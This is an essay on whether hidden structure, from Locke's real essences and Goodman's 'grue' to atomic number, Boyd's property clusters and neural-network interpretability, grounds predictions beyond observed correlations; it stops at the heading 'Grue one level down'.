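# Hidden structure as grounds for predicting properties beyond observed correlations

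## What observed correlations support, and where their support ends

Hidden structure is the inner make-up of a thing that produces its observable properties, such as the atomic composition of a metal or the chain of calculations inside a computer program. Philosophers of science have long asked whether knowing a thing's hidden structure justifies predictions that a record of its observable properties does not. Chemists assume it does when they predict how a compound will behave before anyone has made it. The same question now applies to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because some researchers claim to find structure inside these networks and hope to use it to predict how the networks will behave.

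Two properties correlate when things with one have the other more often than things without it. To project a property is to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and a property or class that supports this is projectible. Observed cases always come from some range of places, dates and conditions, such as the temperatures a laboratory could reach. Someone who predicts that a correlation will hold for the next case is claiming more than that it held within the observed range.

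Even a perfect correlation may support very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* gives an example. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men in the room are third sons. The two generalisations have the same grammatical form, but people will say that an untested object would conduct electricity if it were copper, while nobody will say that a passer-by would be a third son if he came into the room.

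### One record, many continuations

A small case with numbers, from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows how little a finite record fixes. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Three trials show that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? Two formulas that fit the trials are

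- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with arithmetic modulo 19, which means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The product in f₂ is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the formulas agree on every tested number. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9. So f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9.

Many more rules than these fit the three trials. Ebtekar and colleagues count 19¹⁶, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each of the 19 possible answers at 0. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs tried, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the record, and they divide equally among the k answers at any untried input. A fourth trial would eliminate 18/19 of the remaining rules, and the rest would still divide equally among the 19 possible answers to a fifth.

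Most people would still bet on f₁ because it is simpler, but that preference is hard to justify. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, supports choosing a rule from a small family, because a large family will contain a rule that fits any data. The straight-line formulas a₁x + a₀ make up a family of 361 rules, while the cubic formulas make up a family of 130,321. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the formulas x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so someone who chose that family in advance would also have been choosing from a small family.

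The simpler rule is also sometimes wrong. If we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines meeting at one point inside the circle, then one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling fits all five counts, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. We can calculate this without drawing the figure, from how the regions arise. The circle starts as one region, and each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. Six points make 15 lines, and every set of four points makes one crossing, so there are also 15 crossings, and 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. Geometry is an easier case because a proof supplies the structure, whereas researchers have to infer the structure of a metal or a neural network from evidence.

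Goodman had raised the problem for words rather than numbers in 1946. He defined "grue" as follows: a thing is grue if somebody examines it before a chosen future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue. A notebook full of green emeralds therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and the two disagree about the first emerald that someone examines after t. If it is grue, it is blue. (No stone has to change colour for this; the definition only sorts stones by when people look at them.)

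A natural objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. Goodman replied by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" would include the date. Neither vocabulary has a formal advantage. Goodman argued that "green" overrides "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past projections. That seems right as a description of how people choose words, but it gives no reason to expect emeralds first examined after t to be green.

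Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book on the riddle. He illustrates the problem with appeals to simplicity by introducing a symbol Ξ, defined so that all of a theory's laws hold exactly when Ξ = 0. Any theory, however contrived, can then be written as one short law. His own proposal ties simplicity to the quantities that people can measure directly, so defining a symbol like Ξ does not by itself make a theory simpler.

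Hidden structure seems to offer a different sort of reason for a prediction than observed correlations do. Emeralds are commonly green because traces of chromium in them absorb other colours of light, and the date on which somebody first looks at a stone has no effect on that process. David Hume's older objection, that past regularities never by themselves justify a prediction, applies to chromium as much as to colour. Still, knowing about the chromium adds something to a record of observed colours.

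### The inference in five steps

Chromium in a crystal such as emerald can also glow red under ultraviolet light, provided the crystal contains little iron. Suppose a gemmologist wants to predict that a stone will glow before anyone has tested it under a lamp. The argument for that prediction has five steps, and each can fail.

1. **Observed things share certain marks.** The stones in the collection are all green, say, and have the same crystal shape. The record may be mistaken, or lopsided: a dealer who discards pale stones passes on a collection in which every emerald is deep green.
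2. **A hidden structure explains the marks.** The gemmologist puts the green down to chromium. But different structures can produce the same marks. Vanadium also colours some emeralds green, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of jade, a single name for two distinct minerals.
3. **That structure produces a further property under stated conditions.** This is the link from chromium to the red glow. It may be no more than another correlation that nobody has explained. Or the conditions may be incomplete: a gemmologist who had only ever studied stones with little iron would have had no occasion to mention iron.
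4. **A new case has the structure and meets the conditions.** Checking this properly may be costly, and people are tempted to judge by the marks. Green glass passes that test. An investigator who relies on it has gone back to the correlation that the argument was supposed to improve on.
5. **So the new case will have the further property.** If the earlier steps hold without exception, this follows. If the structure only tends to produce the property, or if something outside the structure can interfere, it is merely likely.

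Doubt also accumulates with each step. An investigator who is 90 per cent sure of each of the first four steps, given the ones before it, can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four hold. A long-observed and well-understood correlation may warrant more confidence than that.

In return, the five-step argument can predict the red glow in emeralds even if nobody has recorded it in one, because the evidence that chromium glows may come from other things that contain it, such as rubies. Plain projection can predict the glow in new emeralds only if somebody has already recorded it in old ones.

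### Neural networks and the words for their parts

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by in this arithmetic. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired ones. The weights do not change after training ends. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations vary with the input.

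Most current language models are transformers, which treat text as a sequence of positions, each holding a word or part of a word. An attention head is a transformer component that moves information between positions, for instance from a noun to the later position where the model predicts a verb that must agree with it.

An engineer with access to a network can print out every weight and activation. The structure is hidden only in the sense that having these billions of numbers is not enough to understand what they do together. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained network that produce its outputs. It looks for mechanisms, which are parts and their interactions, organised so that they produce a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea of a mechanism to the philosophy of biology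 and neighbouring sciences. It also gives the field's usual reason for looking inside a network, which is that many different procedures can accomplish the same task, so success does not reveal which one the network uses.

A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as the colour red or a plural subject. Early researchers on image networks hoped to find one feature per neuron (a single unit of the network). Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect networks spread each feature over many neurons and use the same neurons for many features, which is called superposition. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carries out one computation.

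Most of the evidence comes from probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a component, made to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, while patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. If a probe can read "plural" at some point in a language model, the information is present there. Researchers have evidence that the model uses this information if patching in the activations from a singular sentence changes the model's verb from "are" to "is".

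### What test scores leave open

Developers usually judge a network by its score on examples that they held back from training. These examples are new to the network but usually come from the same source as the training set, and so from the same range of inputs, which makes them in-distribution. Out-of-distribution inputs come from outside that range. Learning theory guarantees that, given enough random examples and a suitably limited family of rules, a rule that fits the examples will very probably make few errors on further inputs from the same source. This guarantee does not cover inputs from another source.

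Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate Goodman's riddle using an image classifier in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. One rule that fits the data is to name the animal shown. Another is to name the animal shown if the pixel is red and the other animal if it is yellow. The two rules are about equally easy for a network to represent, and no test on photographs with a red top-left pixel can distinguish them.

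Nobody expects a real network to learn the perverse rule about the pixel, but networks do learn less bizarre rules that also fit the observed data and fail on other cases. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The likely cause is a shortcut of answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, which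 mostly works on the training data but always gives the wrong answer on the swapped pairs.

The effect seen in BERT has turned up again in a recent speech model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On held-back recordings from the training source, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the held-back recordings did worst. A version of the model with a decoder four times the size showed a smaller gap, with error rates over three seeds differing by up to 0.06 points on the held-back recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

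Neither experiment measures how often test scores are misleading. McCoy and colleagues chose sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, yet their 100 copies still behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main groups of sentences. Many networks handle many unfamiliar inputs well, but the ordinary test score could not be used to predict which copies would fail.

Aaronson and colleagues prove that a learned rule carries over to new inputs under certain conditions. Suppose each input consists of n separate quantities, such as pixels, and both the true rule and the learned rule depend on at most k of them. If the new inputs resemble the training inputs in the quantities that either rule uses, the learned rule will stay accurate however much the other quantities change. The number of training examples required grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate and d measures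 how flexible the family of rules is. This favours "green" over "grue", since "grue" depends on the date as well as the stone, but only for a learner whose labels are already green and blue. If the labels were grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" would be the rule that ignores the date.

The theorem's condition must cover the learned rule as well as the true one, because if the colour of the corner pixel never varied in training, a network may depend on it without making a single mistake. Anyone using the guarantee therefore needs to know what the network's answer depends on, which the test score doesn't show. They could try photographs with a yellow corner, if they thought of it, or look inside the network to work out whether the corner pixel affects the answer.

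## Nominal kinds and real kinds

A nominal kind is a class defined by observable marks that people choose. Gold is a nominal kind if the name applies to whatever has marks such as a yellow colour and great weight. The members of a real kind share a hidden structure or mechanism that accounts for their common properties. The difference matters for predicting how the next piece of gold will behave, because two things can match in every chosen mark and still behave differently in the next test.

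### Locke's gold ring

John Locke drew this distinction in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) by separating two meanings of "essence". A thing's real essence is the make-up of its invisibly small parts, which determines its observable properties. The nominal essence of a sort of thing is the idea people attach to its name. The ring on Locke's finger, for example, counted as "gold" because of its colour, weight, ability to melt and "fixedness", meaning that fire did not burn or boil it away. Some arrangement of tiny parts had to produce these properties, but Locke did not know what it was and had no word for it. He thought a triangle's real and nominal essences were the same, because having three sides both defines it and produces all its other properties.

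In *Of the Names of Substances*, a later chapter of the *Essay*, Locke compared our view of substances to a countryman's view of the clock at Strasbourg. The countryman sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the springs and wheels inside.

Locke concluded that people can sort substances only by nominal essence. In *Real species*, Ayers finds two reasons for this in Locke's work. First, people cannot apply a word according to something they do not know, just as a blind man cannot sort things by colour. Second, a hidden structure would not mark out a sort even if people knew it, because any two animals differ inside to some extent and somebody would still have to decide which internal differences make them different species. People still have to make that decision, although chemistry and biology have since removed much of the ignorance.

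Locke thought that ordinary sorts are not arbitrary, because people copy combinations of qualities that they have found. Nobody combines the voice of a sheep with the shape of a horse. But people copy only a few obvious qualities and leave out others that go together just as firmly. As a result, chemists often looked in vain in one parcel of sulphur or antimony for qualities that they had found in another. Locke wrote that if people could sort by real essence, two members of a sort could no more differ in their properties than two circles could.

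Locke applied this view to prediction in *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*. Suppose that trials have always found gold's yellow colour, weight, malleability, fusibility and fixedness together, and that a new sample shows four of the five. Locke held that nobody can be certain of the fifth, because nobody can see any connection between it and the other four. He allowed that the fifth might be highly probable, but denied that high probability amounts to knowledge.

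Locke thought this would change if we could discover the shape, size and motion of the particles of two bodies. We would then know "without trial" several of the ways in which the bodies would act on each other, just as a watchmaker knows that a scrap of paper on the balance will stop a watch. It might then be easy to see why nitric acid dissolves silver but not gold, while aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids, dissolves gold but not silver.

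Chemists now have that explanation. Nitric acid pulls electrons from silver atoms, and the charged atoms pass into the liquid. Gold holds its electrons more tightly, so nitric acid alone dissolves almost none of it. In aqua regia, chloride from the hydrochloric acid binds to each gold atom that does lose electrons and keeps it in solution, which allows the reaction to continue. Chloride also combines with silver to form an insoluble crust that protects the metal underneath. A chemist who knows this could predict both results without testing either metal.

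Locke was too pessimistic in doubting that anybody would ever get so far, but he also pointed to an ignorance he thought "more incurable". Even someone who knew the shape and motion of every particle could not see why they produce a sensation of yellow rather than blue. Physicists can calculate that gold absorbs blue light and reflects most of the rest, but they still had to learn by observation that people see the reflected light as yellow.

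### Mill on white things and sulphur

John Stuart Mill compared classes by how much their members have in common. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he observed that white things share whiteness, whatever follows from it, and little else. For example, white paint stays cooler in sunlight than black paint, but only because it reflects more light. Generations of study had not exhausted the common properties of sulphur or phosphorus, and chemists kept experimenting, fully expecting to find more. Mill used "Kind", with a capital letter, only for classes like sulphur, whose members differ from everything else in an unlimited number of ways.

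This is why identifying a substance is useful. Mill remarks that we recognise water by some of its properties and can then affirm innumerable others. We could not do so unless those others always accompanied the ones we recognise it by.

Mill's contrast can serve as a rough test of whether a class is projectible. Isaac Newton was both a human being and a Christian. Physiologists keep finding new properties common to human beings, whereas nobody looks for properties that all Christians share apart from the causes and effects of their belief.

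Mill did not require a Kind's shared properties to come from a hidden structure, and his definition even excludes some classes that have one. He held that two classes were not distinct Kinds if all the differences between them followed from a few primary differences. Gold atoms have 79 protons and silver atoms have 47, and most of the other differences between the metals follow from that one. Gold and silver would therefore seem not to be distinct Kinds by Mill's definition. In 1901, the American philosopher Charles Peirce objected that scientists hope to trace every property they study to such causes, so each success would remove a class from Mill's Kinds.

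Peirce's objection seems right, and the usual modern view reverses Mill's condition, so that a common cause of the shared properties counts in favour of a real kind. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, reports that Mill's account never won wide acceptance. John Venn used the phrase "natural kind" in 1866 when discussing Mill, but it became common only after 1970.

### Pyrite, water's double and jade

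Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke brought the phrase back while working on the meaning of words. In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), Putnam argued against the view that the meaning of "lemon" is a list of properties such as yellow peel and a tart taste. A thing can lack some of the listed properties and still belong to the kind, as a green lemon or a three-legged tiger does. Matching the list is not enough either. Putnam imagined a few freak oranges with all the usual properties of lemons. Only a biologist could tell them from lemons, but they would still be oranges.

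On Putnam's account, people who call a fruit a lemon suggest that it probably has the familiar characteristics of a lemon, and that something in its nature, shared with other lemons, probably accounts for them. Scientists have to find out what that something is. Putnam's examples were chromosome structure for lemons and the ability to give up protons for acids. In 1970 he wrote of "deep-lying mechanisms" that hold the characteristics of a kind together, and he later used the phrase "hidden structure".

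Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, is an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that the English word "water" already referred to H₂O and not to XYZ, because English speakers used it for the liquid around them and for whatever else had the same nature.

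Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, reached a similar conclusion about gold. Pyrite, or fool's gold, has many of the marks by which people first recognised gold, but it is not gold, because gold is the element with atomic number 79, meaning that each atom has 79 protons. A substance could even have all of those marks and still not be gold. Something can also belong to a kind without having the kind's supposed marks. Tigers, for example, would still be tigers if optical illusions had misled everyone about how they look.

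Someone who cares only about prediction has a practical reason to follow this usage. A prospector who mistakes pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur, for gold will expect a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre and find about 5. The prospector will also expect a lump of it to flatten under a hammer, but it will shatter. Putnam's XYZ is a less clear case, because he stipulated that it resembles water under all ordinary conditions. Still, an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody would have grounds to expect the same of XYZ.

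The name "jade" covers two minerals with different structures. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, and chemists did not distinguish them until 1863. Both minerals are tough, often green and easy to polish, so carvers could safely project those properties from one piece of jade to the next. They could not safely project density, which is about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre for jadeite and about 3.0 for nephrite. A dealer who had handled only jadeite would wrongly predict the density of a nephrite carving, and weighing another hundred pieces of jadeite would not have revealed the mistake. People went on using "jade" for both minerals after 1863, so discovering a hidden structure does not by itself settle how people will use a word.

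Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same as Kripke's*, argues that Kripke and Putnam held different theories, although philosophers often speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory. Both held that a kind term gets its meaning from the things it refers to rather than from a description of them. Kripke also claimed that if gold has atomic number 79, it has that number necessarily, so nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold, even though it took experiments to discover the number. Putnam came to reject the parallel claim that water is necessarily H₂O, along with the idea of any necessity beyond what physics requires. Hacking adds that essences never had a role in Putnam's analysis. Putnam thought that hidden structure usually determines a kind, but he always insisted that what counts as a natural kind is relative to people's interests.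 Kripke said much less about what natural kinds are.

Predicting how a new sample of gold will behave doesn't require Kripke's stronger claim, because the prediction depends on the laws that hold in the actual world, whether or not they could have been different. Putnam's point about interests matters more, because it bears on which structure a predictor should examine. He had already argued in 1970 that a complete physical description of a fruit might not reveal that it was a lemon, because the reader would also need a theory that chromosomes were the part that mattered.

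### Clusters that a mechanism maintains

Gold is an easy case because every gold atom has exactly 79 protons. Nothing so tidy separates mallards from other ducks. From the 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd worked out an account of kinds for such cases, which he named homeostatic property clusters. (Homeostasis is the biologists' word for a process that keeps something steady, as sweating and shivering keep body temperature steady.)

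The account begins with properties that occur together far more often than they would by chance. Wild mallards, for example, have webbed feet, feed at the surface of shallow water and fly well, and the males have green heads in the breeding season. None of these properties is essential to being a mallard, since a mallard that loses a foot is still a mallard.

Something also has to keep the properties together. Some of them may make others more likely, as webbed feet favour living on water, or an underlying mechanism may produce several at once. Mallards share many properties because they inherit similar genes from common ancestors, mate mostly with one another and grow up in similar surroundings. On Boyd's account, a set of properties that occurred together by coincidence would not make a kind, however long the coincidence lasted.

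The kind's definition therefore includes both the cluster and whatever maintains it. Biologists have to discover which properties and processes belong in the definition, and cannot do so by reflecting on the word "mallard".

Finally, the mechanism may work imperfectly, which leaves the kind with vague boundaries. Mallards interbreed with American black ducks, and their offspring have some properties of each. There may be no fact about whether a particular hybrid is a mallard. Boyd thought scientists should accept this vagueness, because a sharper definition would fit the causes less well. The cluster can also change as a species evolves.

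Locke used irregular births and creatures that fall between sorts as evidence against the idea that nature makes each species from a fixed mould. Boyd could agree and still deny that species are merely nominal kinds, because ancestry and interbreeding keep the properties of mallards together. But he has to give up Locke's comparison with circles. Members of such a kind can differ, so a prediction about the next mallard is only probable.

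Knowing the mechanism behind a cluster of properties gives some idea of when those properties will stop occurring together. Farmers who keep ducks choose which birds mate, which interferes with one of the processes that hold the cluster together. Pekin ducks descend from mallards, but they are white, heavy and poor fliers. Nobody could have predicted this from a long record of wild mallards alone. Someone who knew how breeding maintains the cluster would expect a farmed flock to become less like wild mallards over the generations, although not necessarily to turn white.

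Some species fit the account less well. Magnus discusses deep-sea anglerfish, whose males and females look like quite different animals. In some species, a tiny male attaches itself to a far larger female. The sexes share the ancestry and interbreeding that produce both forms, but not a single cluster of visible properties. A defender of Boyd can define the kind by these causes, but then predicting an anglerfish's size requires knowing its sex as well as its species.

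Hilary Kornblith built a theory of induction on Boyd's clusters in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993). He argued that induction is reliable because the world contains real kinds. When a mechanism binds properties together, even a small sample can be a good guide to the rest of the kind. For example, a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a compound can expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature.

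Kornblith also thought that human minds suit such a world, and research on young children gives this some support. In experiments from 1986, the psychologists Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed four-year-olds a flamingo and a bat and told them a different fact about each. They asked which fact was true of a blackbird that looked much more like the bat. The children mostly answered by the kind of animal rather than its appearance.

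Kornblith's claim helps explain why "green" has served people better than "grue" would have, since nobody knows of a mechanism that unites grue things. The claim goes too far if it means that all reliable induction depends on kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one-kilogram things do not form a kind, and that Newton's law of gravitation concerns a quantity rather than a particular kind of thing. Yet we can predict with great confidence that the next one-kilogram object, whatever it is, will weigh about 9.8 newtons at the Earth's surface. The special advantage of a kind is that identifying something as a member supports many predictions about it.

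### Which structure predicts which property

Atomic number is the standard example of a hidden structure, but it is often the wrong one for predicting a particular property. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, whose atoms have six protons each. This is enough to predict that both will burn in oxygen to give carbon dioxide, but not that they will differ in hardness. Diamond scores 10 on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by what they can scratch, while graphite scores between 1 and 2 and is soft enough to write with.

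Diamond and graphite differ because their carbon atoms are arranged differently. In diamond, each atom bonds strongly to four neighbours in a rigid three-dimensional network. In graphite, each atom bonds to three neighbours in a flat sheet, and only weak forces hold the sheets together, so they separate easily. The arrangement also explains why graphite conducts electricity and diamond does not. Each carbon atom has four outer electrons, and in graphite one of them is free to move along the sheet. Someone who inferred that graphite is hard because diamond is hard and both are carbon would be badly wrong, even though the inference relies on a real hidden structure.

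Heavy water is water in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, while a deuterium nucleus also contains a neutron, which roughly doubles the atom's mass but leaves its atomic number at 1. Heavy water still has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, and it looks like ordinary water and dissolves salt. But it freezes at 3.8 °C, and rats given nothing else to drink die after about a week, when it makes up nearly half of the water in their bodies. Bonds to deuterium generally break more slowly than bonds to ordinary hydrogen, and this upsets the timing of reactions in living cells.

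H₂O was supposed to be the hidden structure of water, and heavy water fits that formula because deuterium is an isotope of hydrogen. Someone relying on the formula alone would predict that a rat can live on heavy water, but a rat given nothing else to drink will die. That result doesn't depend on whether heavy water counts as water, which is partly a question about how to use the word.

Extra neutrons usually affect chemistry much less. An atom of carbon-13 has only about 8 per cent more mass than an atom of carbon-12, so its bonds break at nearly the same rate, and a chemist can normally ignore the difference. But extra neutrons matter in nuclear engineering. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons, while uranium-238 cannot, even though it has the same number of protons and almost the same chemistry.

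These cases give a partial answer to Locke's worry that somebody has to decide which internal differences count. Once people say which property they want to predict, they can find out by experiment which internal differences affect it. For example, the arrangement of carbon atoms affects hardness but has little effect on what the carbon turns into when it burns. But this answer also weakens the idea that each substance has one hidden structure from which all its properties follow. The fact that two samples share a structure is grounds for predicting that they share a property only if that structure produces the property.

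### Gallium before the atom

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev's prediction of gallium raises a different difficulty, because he made it without knowing the hidden structure. In 1869 he arranged the known elements by atomic weight and saw that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. The arrangement had gaps, and in 1871 he described the element he expected in the gap below aluminium and named it eka-aluminium. The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered it in 1875 and named it gallium.

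| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Gallium as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms in the oxide | two of metal to three of oxygen | two of metal to three of oxygen |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.9 |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured gallium's density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave about 5.9. Chemists found two more of the elements Mendeleev had described in detail, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

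He estimated the properties of a missing element largely by interpolating from those of the elements around it in the table. The method can be checked on selenium, which chemists already knew. Its neighbours are sulphur above, tellurium below, arsenic on one side and bromine on the other. Their atomic weights, in modern figures, are 32.1, 127.6, 74.9 and 79.9, which average 78.6. Selenium's measured weight is 79.0.

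Mendeleev's success shows that someone can predict in detail the properties of a substance nobody has seen without knowing its hidden structure. He knew nothing of protons, and physicists did not identify the electron until 1897. He relied on a correlation, although an unusually rich one that connected dozens of elements and several properties of each.

A follower of Kornblith could reply that the pattern held only because of the structure of atoms, whether or not Mendeleev knew about it. This is true, and the structure of atoms explains why his predictions succeeded. But it could not have been his reason for making them, because it was not yet known.

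Later knowledge of atomic structure did improve on Mendeleev's pattern. He placed tellurium before iodine because of their chemical properties. Since he was ordering the elements by weight, he inferred that chemists had overestimated the weight of tellurium. But tellurium is in fact heavier, with an atomic weight of 127.6 against iodine's 126.9. In 1913 Henry Moseley, an English physicist, found that the frequencies of the X-rays that elements emit rise in regular steps from one element to the next, and he connected the steps with the charge of the nucleus. Tellurium has a nuclear charge of 52 and iodine 53, so Mendeleev's order was correct, but it follows charge rather than weight.

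Because atomic numbers are whole numbers, they also show where elements are missing and where none can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there can be no element between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. Moseley found gaps at 43, 61 and 75, and later researchers filled all three. Atomic weights set no such limits, and in the early 1900s Mendeleev proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen. Neither exists, because hydrogen has a single proton and no element can have fewer.

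The pattern alone was enough to predict the properties of gallium, which had known elements on every side. It failed at the edge of the table, where Mendeleev had to extrapolate and could not explain why the pattern held.

### Kinds and people's interests

If the relevant structure depends on which property someone wants to predict, kinds may seem to depend on people as much as on nature. *Externalism without Essentialism* describes a strong realist position that denies this. On this view, natural kinds exist independently of minds and interests, and two kinds can overlap only if one includes the other, as mammals include whales.

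Carbon is a difficult case for this view. Diamond is made of the same element as graphite but has the same arrangement of atoms as silicon. The class of carbon samples therefore overlaps with the class of crystals that have the diamond arrangement, and neither includes the other. Yet both classes are useful for prediction. Chemists can use the first to predict what will form when a sample burns, and physicists can use the second to predict how a crystal's atoms are bonded.

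John Dupré accepts many overlapping kinds of this sort, a view he named promiscuous realism. He holds that there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, and that the divisions are real even though people choose among them according to their interests. Gardeners group calla lilies with other lilies and botanists do not, and Dupré thinks neither group is mistaken. Magnus makes a similar point about Plato's comparison between classifying things and carving an animal at its joints. A butcher has one purpose and one good set of cuts, but scientists may describe the same pig as molecules, cells or metabolic systems. For Magnus, a class is a natural kind for a particular domain if scientists cannot explain and predict what happens there without it.

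Hacking was more sceptical. In a lecture published in 2007, he agreed that some classifications are more natural than others but argued that philosophers had used "natural kind" for so many different things that the phrase no longer refers to any definite class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also argued against the view that scientists invent what they classify, because some categories with a social history still correspond to real divisions.

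Anjan Chakravartty describes some properties as "sociable", meaning that they tend to occur together. Sociability comes in degrees. Electrons always have the same mass and charge, whereas the properties of a biological species go together much more loosely. How sociable properties are does not depend on us, but how much sociability is enough to make a kind, and which of the many groupings deserve a name, depend partly on people's interests.

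Locke wrote that the essences of sorts are "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd agreed that kinds are partly human workmanship, because people devise classifications to serve the explanations and predictions of some discipline. But whether a classification serves them depends on causes the discipline does not control. Alchemists, for example, wanted a class of base metals that would turn into gold in a furnace, but their interest could not make such a class exist.

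Muhammad Ali Khalidi gives a similar reply. He identifies kinds with nodes in causal networks, places where some properties regularly lead to many others. People's interests guide which part of the network they study but don't create the connections they find there. A zoologist who studies ancestry classes a tapeworm with other flatworms, while a doctor classes it with other gut parasites. The zoologist can predict features of its anatomy and the doctor can predict some of its effects on a patient, so both have found real connections. Researchers who sort neural network circuits in different ways could give the same reply, if circuits turn out to form real kinds.

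Neither reply gives the strong realist a single inventory of kinds independent of human purposes, but projection does not need one. It needs only a class whose members share whatever produces the property someone wants to predict, and whether they share it does not depend on anyone's interests. A shopper may care whether vitamin C came from an orange or a factory, but either will prevent scurvy because the molecules are the same.

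Interests still affect how closely two samples must match. A chemist who wants to know whether a piece of silicon will react with fluorine can disregard one phosphorus atom per million. A chip manufacturer has to account for that much phosphorus, because at room temperature it makes pure silicon conduct electricity roughly a million times better.

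## Whether hidden structure escapes the problem of induction

David Hume's objection to induction concerned hidden structure from the start. *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), uses bread as its main example. We can perceive a loaf's colour, weight and texture, but not what makes it nourishing. Hume called such unseen causes "secret powers". When a new loaf looks and feels like the ones we have eaten, we presume that it has the same secret powers and expect it to nourish us too.

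When we eat bread, we presume that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Hume did not suggest that we stop, but he could find no reasoning that supports this presumption. It cannot be proved like a theorem in geometry, because there is no contradiction in supposing that something falls from the clouds, looks exactly like snow and tastes of salt. Nor can experience support it, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

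Hume denied that a long run of nourishing loaves reveals a connection between the look of bread and its secret powers. He replied that this defense of induction restates the difficulty, because experience has shown only that certain loaves had certain powers when people ate them. He wrote that the secret nature of things may change "without any change in their sensible qualities", and that this sometimes happens. A poisoned loaf, for example, can look like any other.

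Much of bread's nourishment comes from starch, which the enzyme amylase breaks down into sugars, so Hume was wrong to think that nobody could ever discover which qualities make bread nourishing. A chemist can test a loaf for starch instead of judging it by its looks. But although amylase has broken down the starch in every meal anyone has studied, Hume would still ask why it should do so in the next one. Chemists can answer by describing the shapes of the molecules, and physicists can explain the shapes, but each explanation relies on further observed regularities. Hume expected this, because he thought science could trace many effects to a few general causes, such as gravity and the cohesion of matter, but could not explain why those causes operate.

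### Grue one level down

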